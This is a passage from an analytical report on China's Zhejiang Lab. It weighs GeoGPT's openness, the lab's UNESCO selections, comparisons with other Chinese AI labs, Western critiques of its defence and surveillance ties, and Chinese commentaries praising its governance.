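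People who download the model and run it on their own computers avoid most of this risk. Stephenson, Ye and Xiao, in *GeoGPT: Open science in practice*, see the most promise for it among young researchers and students in poorer countries, but many of them will not have the hardware to run it.

The argument over openness is partly about definitions. The lab has released model weights, its retrieval tools and the 938 test questions. As of April 2025, it planned to name the publishers and journals it had trained on, but not the individual articles. That is more than many AI companies disclose. But Cleverley uses "open science" to mean that others can rebuild the model and check it for bias, and the lab's disclosures are not enough for either.

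The dispute contributed to a rift between geological organisations. In March 2025 the International Union of Geological Sciences suspended its links with Deep-time Digital Earth for a year, after some countries had hinted that they might leave the union. The union's *Decision on the concerns raised about the DDE program* lists eight matters to resolve, including the programme's relationship with GeoGPT. The union stressed that it was not questioning anyone's integrity. Chuchla and Ludden say GeoGPT is now independent of both organisations, but it is not independent of the lab, since their committee reports to a group of managers that includes Wang Jian.

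### What selection for UNESCO's science decade certifies

Jiang reports that in July 2026 three of the lab's projects won places in UNESCO's International Decade of Sciences for Sustainable Development: GeoGPT; a set of AI challenges in science; and the Olive Leaf plan (橄榄叶计划), which offers use of the constellation to researchers around the world.

The criteria, which the Latvian Council of Science published with a call for proposals, are mostly about a project's plans. A project must be scientifically sound, support the UN's development goals, have funding, stay open to new partners and report on its progress. Selection therefore shows that UNESCO found the proposals credible and relevant, not that anyone measured GeoGPT's accuracy, audited its handling of data or checked the constellation's computing power.

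Selection under the UN's "Science Decade" is not especially rare. SKLFS's *USTC-led initiative selected as a global Programme under the UN's "Science Decade"* (2026) reports that a July 2026 round admitted 22 programmes, and IAU's *Science at a Turning Point* (2026) counts 396 initiatives under the decade. These initiatives include Deep-time Digital Earth (DDE), which lists GeoGPT among its planned results. DDE dates its selection to February 2025, a month before the geological union suspended links with it over its governance.

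Under one criterion, partners must promise to make all their data and results open, in line with UNESCO's recommendation on open science. Cleverley and other critics of GeoGPT could now ask the lab to apply that promise to the model's training data.

### Comparison with other Chinese AI labs

Shanghai AI Laboratory is the most direct competitor because it also builds large models for science. Its *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) introduces a model that handles images and text and has one trillion parameters, over four times as many as 021. The team reports that it can do more than 100 specialised tasks in fields such as chemistry and earth science, and that it beats closed commercial models at some scientific work. These are also a developer's claims, but unlike Jiang's description of 021, they are specific enough for others to check.

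*MSEarth* (2025) tests how well AI models interpret figures and text from earth science. In seismology, Shanghai's Intern-S1 answered 72 percent of questions correctly, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 69 percent and GPT-4o at 52 percent. GeoGPT is not among the 13 models in that set of results, possibly because it works mainly with text. The benchmark may not be fully independent, as one entry seems to be a Shanghai model tuned for this test.

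The Beijing Academy of AI has a clearer record of outside use. Some of its BGE models turn text into numbers so that a computer can search by meaning, and others sort search results by relevance. *Graphs RAG at Scale* (2026), a study of how to improve chatbots' search, uses three BGE models as ready-made parts, though one study doesn't show how widely people use them. The GeoGPT team has released the same two kinds of tool for geoscience, so counting the outside projects that use each lab's tools would be a fair way to compare the labs.

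Zhejiang Lab looks less visible than the Shanghai and Beijing labs as a maker of AI models, but that does not prove its models are worse. AI benchmarks also do not cover its most distinctive project, the satellite constellation. There is too little recent evidence to include Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen, in the comparison.

Any ranking of the four labs on AI safety would be premature. Zhejiang Lab's contribution includes a governance framework for GeoGPT, its geology assistant. *GeoGPT: Building a Governance Framework for Trustworthy AI in Geological Sciences* (2025) outlines the framework, which provides for assessments of risk and bias and for consultation with experts and the public. These are sensible rules for running one application, but they are not evidence that the lab researches whether powerful models might deceive their users or help someone build a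 weapon.

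## How Western analysts and Chinese commentators judge the lab

Western critics of Zhejiang Lab have concentrated on whether it is dangerous to work with. The two main Chinese accounts, by Zhou and Jiang, are about how productive and influential it is, and neither discusses the danger. An answer to one of these three questions does not settle the others. For example, how much valuable research a lab publishes does not show whether it passes anything useful to the police or the army.

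### The Strategy Risks report

The main Western critique is "Shared Labs, Shared Harm", which Strategy Risks published in December 2025 with the Human Rights Foundation, an American group that campaigns against authoritarian governments. It covers Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI), which Shanghai Jiao Tong University founded in 2018.

Strategy Risks reviewed tens of thousands of publications, grant records and institutional papers from 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). Its researchers counted 11,000 papers by the two labs together between 2020 and August 2025, NTD reports. About 3,000 of these, or 27 percent, had overseas co-authors.

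Strategy Risks argues that collaborating with Zhejiang Lab is risky because of the lab's "structural embedding with state defense actors". The lab works with six institutes of the Chinese army and with the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company under US sanctions. CETC built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang that combines phone data, checkpoint records and camera footage to flag people for detention. The firm adds that Chinese security laws oblige every organisation to share information with the state, so anything a Western scientist teaches a colleague at the lab could reach the police, even if both only want to study optics.

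The other half of the argument is that Western governments give grants to Western scientists, who then write papers with colleagues at the two labs. Nobody has to check the labs first, because they do not receive the grants themselves. Strategy Risks wants compulsory human-rights checks on research partners and full disclosure of foreign partnerships.

Its clearest example for Zhejiang Lab is a 2024 paper with Carnegie Mellon University on multi-object tracking, which the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research helped to fund. Tracking software finds the objects in each frame of a video and matches them across frames. Police can use it to follow a person through a crowd, and engineers use it to help driverless cars predict where pedestrians will go.

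Accounts of this example differ. The Human Rights Foundation writes that the research "developed systems" for monitoring protests and policing cities. NTD reports only that the paper studied tracking, which Strategy Risks calls a core enabler of surveillance. Action Network's *Tell Universities*, a campaign letter based on the report, likewise describes tracking as underpinning systems for following people or vehicles. Protest monitoring therefore appears to be Strategy Risks' example of what tracking can do, not something the researchers built.

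### What the report's evidence can support

Much of the most alarming material is about the Shanghai institute. The table separates the two labs' ties and joint projects as the press release and news coverage describe them.

| | Zhejiang Lab | SAIRI |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to CETC | Partner | A senior CETC scientist, Lu Jun, has been director since 2020 |
| Other security ties | Six army institutes | Ministry of Public Security; iFlytek and SenseTime, both under US sanctions |
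| Joint research cited | Tracking with Carnegie Mellon and Princeton; optics with MIT; optics and computer vision with Harvard; motion research with Bath | Tracking people or objects in video; tracking animals; medical imaging with Stanford |
| Papers, 2020 to August 2025 | Not given separately | Not given separately |

The 11,000 papers therefore don't show how productive Zhejiang Lab is. Its share could be most of the total or much less, and joint affiliations could inflate either lab's share. The total may also include papers from other laboratories with similar names, as COKI's count seems to.

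Fox News and The Spectator both say the 3,000 papers have Western co-authors, but the Human Rights Foundation calls the co-authors "overseas", which could include researchers in Singapore or Japan. The figure could also be evidence of influence, since it suggests that many foreign scientists find the two labs worth working with.

Only a small share of these papers seems to acknowledge American public funding. The Spectator reports 106 acknowledgements of the National Science Foundation, and the Human Rights Foundation attributes 13 to SAIRI. If both counts cover the same papers, about 93 belong to Zhejiang Lab. Even all 106 would be only 3.5 percent of 3,000 papers. Including other agencies would raise the share, but an acknowledgement shows only that an agency supported someone on the paper.

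The Strategy Risks report cites the lab's 2022 collaboration with MIT on optical phase-shifting, funded partly by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and links the technology to military reconnaissance and biometric monitoring. The description fits a paper by Ríos, Du and colleagues (2022), *Ultra-compact nonvolatile phase shifter based on electrically reprogrammable transparent phase change materials*. A phase shifter slightly delays a beam of light, and a chip with many of them can control where light goes and how beams combine. Ríos and colleagues describe phase shifters as the building blocks of programmable optical chips. They are very general components, somewhat like transistors, so a shared byline on this paper reveals little about any connection to surveillance.

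Of the paper's twelve authors, only Qingyang Du lists Zhejiang Lab as an affiliation. Three others are at Lincoln Laboratory, a research center that MIT runs for the Pentagon. An earlier version, which Ríos and colleagues posted in May 2021, listed Du at MIT with a contact address at Xiamen University in China, and did not mention Zhejiang Lab. Du had probably done most of the work before joining the lab.

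The case is still a concern, because by hiring Du the lab gained someone who knew how to make these devices, and that knowledge may be worth more than the paper. Strategy Risks proposes checks on research partners, but these would probably have missed the case, because in 2021 there was no partnership with the lab to check.

The University of Bath is a better example of cooperation between institutions. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, gave $13 million to a Bath programme called CAMERA 2.0, which formally listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner. According to the Human Rights Foundation, the project focused on gait recognition, or identifying people by how they walk. Its scope was probably wider, since CAMERA stands for Centre for the Analysis of Motion, Entertainment Research and Applications. The $13 million funded the whole programme, and the foundation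 does not say how much of it, if any, paid for work with the lab.

None of the published accounts describes a case in which CETC or the police used a result from research with Zhejiang Lab. Security agencies rarely publish such things, so the lack of a documented case is weak evidence that it never happened. In a press release quoted by Fox News, Strategy Risks wrote that the collaborations "facilitated human rights abuses". Without a documented case, the evidence supports the milder claim in the Human Rights Foundation's own release, that they "risk enabling" such abuses.

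The lab's partnerships with CETC and the army institutes are a stronger basis for criticism than Chinese law, because they are specific to the lab. If the law obliges every organisation to help the security services, it applies equally to a cancer hospital, so the objection is to working with anyone in China. Judging the partnerships would require knowing what the partners work on together and who pays for it.

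### Replies from universities

NTD's article came from its sister newspaper, The Epoch Times. Falun Gong practitioners founded both outlets, which are strongly critical of the Chinese government. The Epoch Times asked the organisations in the report for comment and had received no response by publication. Fox News asked MIT, Harvard and Princeton for comment but printed no reply. None of this coverage includes a response from Zhejiang Lab.

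Some American academics were arguing the opposite at the time, though not in response to the report. More than 700 signed a letter against the SAFE Research Act, a bill then before Congress that would in effect have barred researchers with links to China from federal funding. Steven Kivelson, the Stanford physicist who organised the letter, told Science magazine that he relied on Chinese expertise for his work in quantum physics, and that any military use of it was a long way off.

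Kivelson's defence could apply to much of the lab's work on optical components, which are many steps from any particular use. It is much less convincing for the lab's research on tracking software, which a police force could adapt fairly quickly.

### MERICS and the Pentagon's lists

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a think tank in Berlin, has studied the same kind of risk on a larger scale. Its *AI entanglements* covers 36,951 AI papers from 2017 to 2022 with authors in both China and Europe. It does not name Zhejiang Lab, but its method is a better way to assess the lab.

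MERICS first checked the Chinese partners and found that 16,386 of the papers had a Chinese author from an institution that the army controls or has close ties with. It did not treat all of these papers as dangerous, because such institutions also do medical and environmental research. It then searched for papers on sensitive uses such as biometric surveillance and checked which of them involved high-risk partners. It was most concerned about papers that had both a high-risk partner and a sensitive subject.

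By this standard, the lab's tracking paper with Carnegie Mellon deserves a close look, because its subject is sensitive and the lab has a partnership with CETC. The phase-shifter paper would raise less concern. Strategy Risks gives most weight to the partner, so it treats the two papers much alike.

MERICS also complicates the claim that Western taxpayers pay for China's research. About half of the papers in its data disclosed their funders, and 80 percent of those had Chinese funding. Most involved no formal partnership between institutions and grew out of contacts between individual scientists. That pattern may not hold for Zhejiang Lab's papers with Americans, but it is a reason not to treat each co-authored paper as evidence of an agreement between two institutions.

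The two organisations differ less on whether knowledge can leak. MERICS accepts that Chinese scientists can read what Europeans publish, which limits what a ban could achieve, but it adds that people also learn from each other while doing the research. It recommends more careful checks and opposes ending collaboration altogether. It argues that Europe gains too, since joint Chinese-European papers have been cited more than European papers in general.

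In July 2026, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, published the latest version of its list of research institutions whose activities, it says, make the misuse of American-funded research more likely. The list names 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. Since the start of fiscal year 2026, the department has been barred from funding fundamental research that involves any of them, according to Kharon, a firm that analyses sanctions and security risks.

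The University of Pittsburgh's copy of *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* does not include Zhejiang Lab, SAIRI or Zhejiang University. It does include Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded SAIRI, and Fudan University, which supplied weather models for one of the satellites in Zhejiang Lab's constellation.

Because the lab is not on the list, this rule would not stop the Pentagon from funding another paper with a Zhejiang Lab author, but its absence doesn't show that the Pentagon has investigated and cleared it. The department updates the list at least once a year and added prominent civilian universities in July, so it could still add the lab.

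The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it says aid the Chinese military. It added Alibaba, one of the lab's founders, in June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Pentagon adds Alibaba, Baidu, BYD, and Unitree*. How much this matters for the lab depends on Alibaba's current role there, which is unclear.

China's government rejects the US restrictions. China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson who accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and creating discriminatory barriers to research. The ministry was defending the 88 Chinese institutions on the July list, so its statement, like the list, is not a judgement of Zhejiang Lab in particular.

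### Zhou Guohui's case for the lab

Zhou wrote his commentary for Chao News, a service of Zhejiang's provincial newspaper group, after UNESCO selected three of the lab's projects in July 2026. He calls it rare in the history of Chinese science for a new-type institution outside the national laboratories to win three places at once. The UN science decade began only in 2024, so there are few earlier selections to compare with.

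Zhou mainly tries to explain why the lab has been productive. He credits its mixed governance, arguing that purely administrative institutions become rigid and companies are too short-sighted to pay for basic research, but a lab that combines government and market can avoid both faults. He also credits "organised research" (有组织的科研), in which managers choose a large goal and assemble teams to reach it. In his view, traditional Chinese science has plenty of individual exploration but too little joint work on hard problems. His main evidence is that the first satellites went from approval to orbit in 287 days.

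The lab's own account of its history doesn't fit the first part of this explanation. Zhou says mixed governance avoids rigidity, but the lab's managers told Jiang that its research units became rigid even though it had had mixed governance since 2017. Organised research may deserve more of the credit, since it expanded in 2023, before the satellites, but other changes that year make its effect hard to isolate.

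Zhou is more cautious about influence. He sets the lab three tasks:

- to move from winning places in international programmes to helping write the rules, including standards for AI and scientific data
- to build a lasting research community that attracts leading scientists from around the world and keeps producing original results
- to turn its way of working into a model that other institutions can copy

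Under the second task, he writes that the three selections are impressive, but that real international influence comes from a lasting community of this kind. Although he admires the lab, he is conceding that it has more to do. He also asks, without answering, how it can stay flexible while building permanent structures, and how it can keep its commitment to basic research while running on market lines.

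Zhou wants China's AI standards and ethical frameworks to become part of how the world governs science, and he presents GeoGPT's open design as a good start. This goal could make the lab more controversial abroad. GeoGPT's foreign critics object to a rule in its terms of use that protects the image of the state, and they may see Zhou's goal as a reason for more caution.

### The lab's criticism of itself

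Jiang's article from November 2026 contains the frankest criticism of the lab by its own managers. Besides the rigid units, they describe a recruitment problem that went beyond pay. Sun Yi, the personnel chief, says the lab could not match the titles and projects that famous universities and institutes offered. This suggests that many Chinese researchers still preferred older institutions when the lab began training its own model builders in 2024.

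Tong Guili, the lab's party secretary, describes the reorganisation as a move from asking whether the lab had something to asking whether it was good and strong. The lab has changed its rewards accordingly, and now favours young staff who take on major projects and gives them a separate route to promotion for outstanding contributions. Jiang reports that 95 young staff have become prominent in about two years, many as leaders of projects or parts of projects. If careers depend more on delivering projects, staff may have less reason to publish, and paper counts will become a poorer measure of the lab's productivity.

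These admissions are more believable than the praise around them, because the lab had no need to make them. They also do the lab little harm, since all of the faults predate the reforms and make the present managers' decisions look necessary. The article belongs to a series called "Reform in Progress", and each main section heading pairs a problem with the reform that solved it. The only doubts it mentions, about the low entry requirements for the seed classes, turn into praise by the end of the passage. Jiang names no problem that the lab still has.

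In the article, two foreign scientists who study the earth's structure, Hans Thybo and Irina Artemieva, say the lab's willingness to share its models and tools persuaded them to work with it. But they are based at a Zhejiang research center for Deep-time Digital Earth, the programme that supported GeoGPT's development, so they are partners rather than outside assessors.

Both Chinese accounts come from people or outlets with ties to the lab or to the governments behind it. Zhou helped plan the lab, and its main funder, the province, also controls the newspaper group that published him. China's science ministry oversees Science and Technology Daily. The agreement between the two accounts adds little evidence because they rely on many of the same facts, including the 287 days. A provincial audit that compared the lab's spending with its original targets would be better evidence of productivity.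 Researchers could test Zhou's explanation by comparing new-type institutions that adopted organised research with similar ones that did not.
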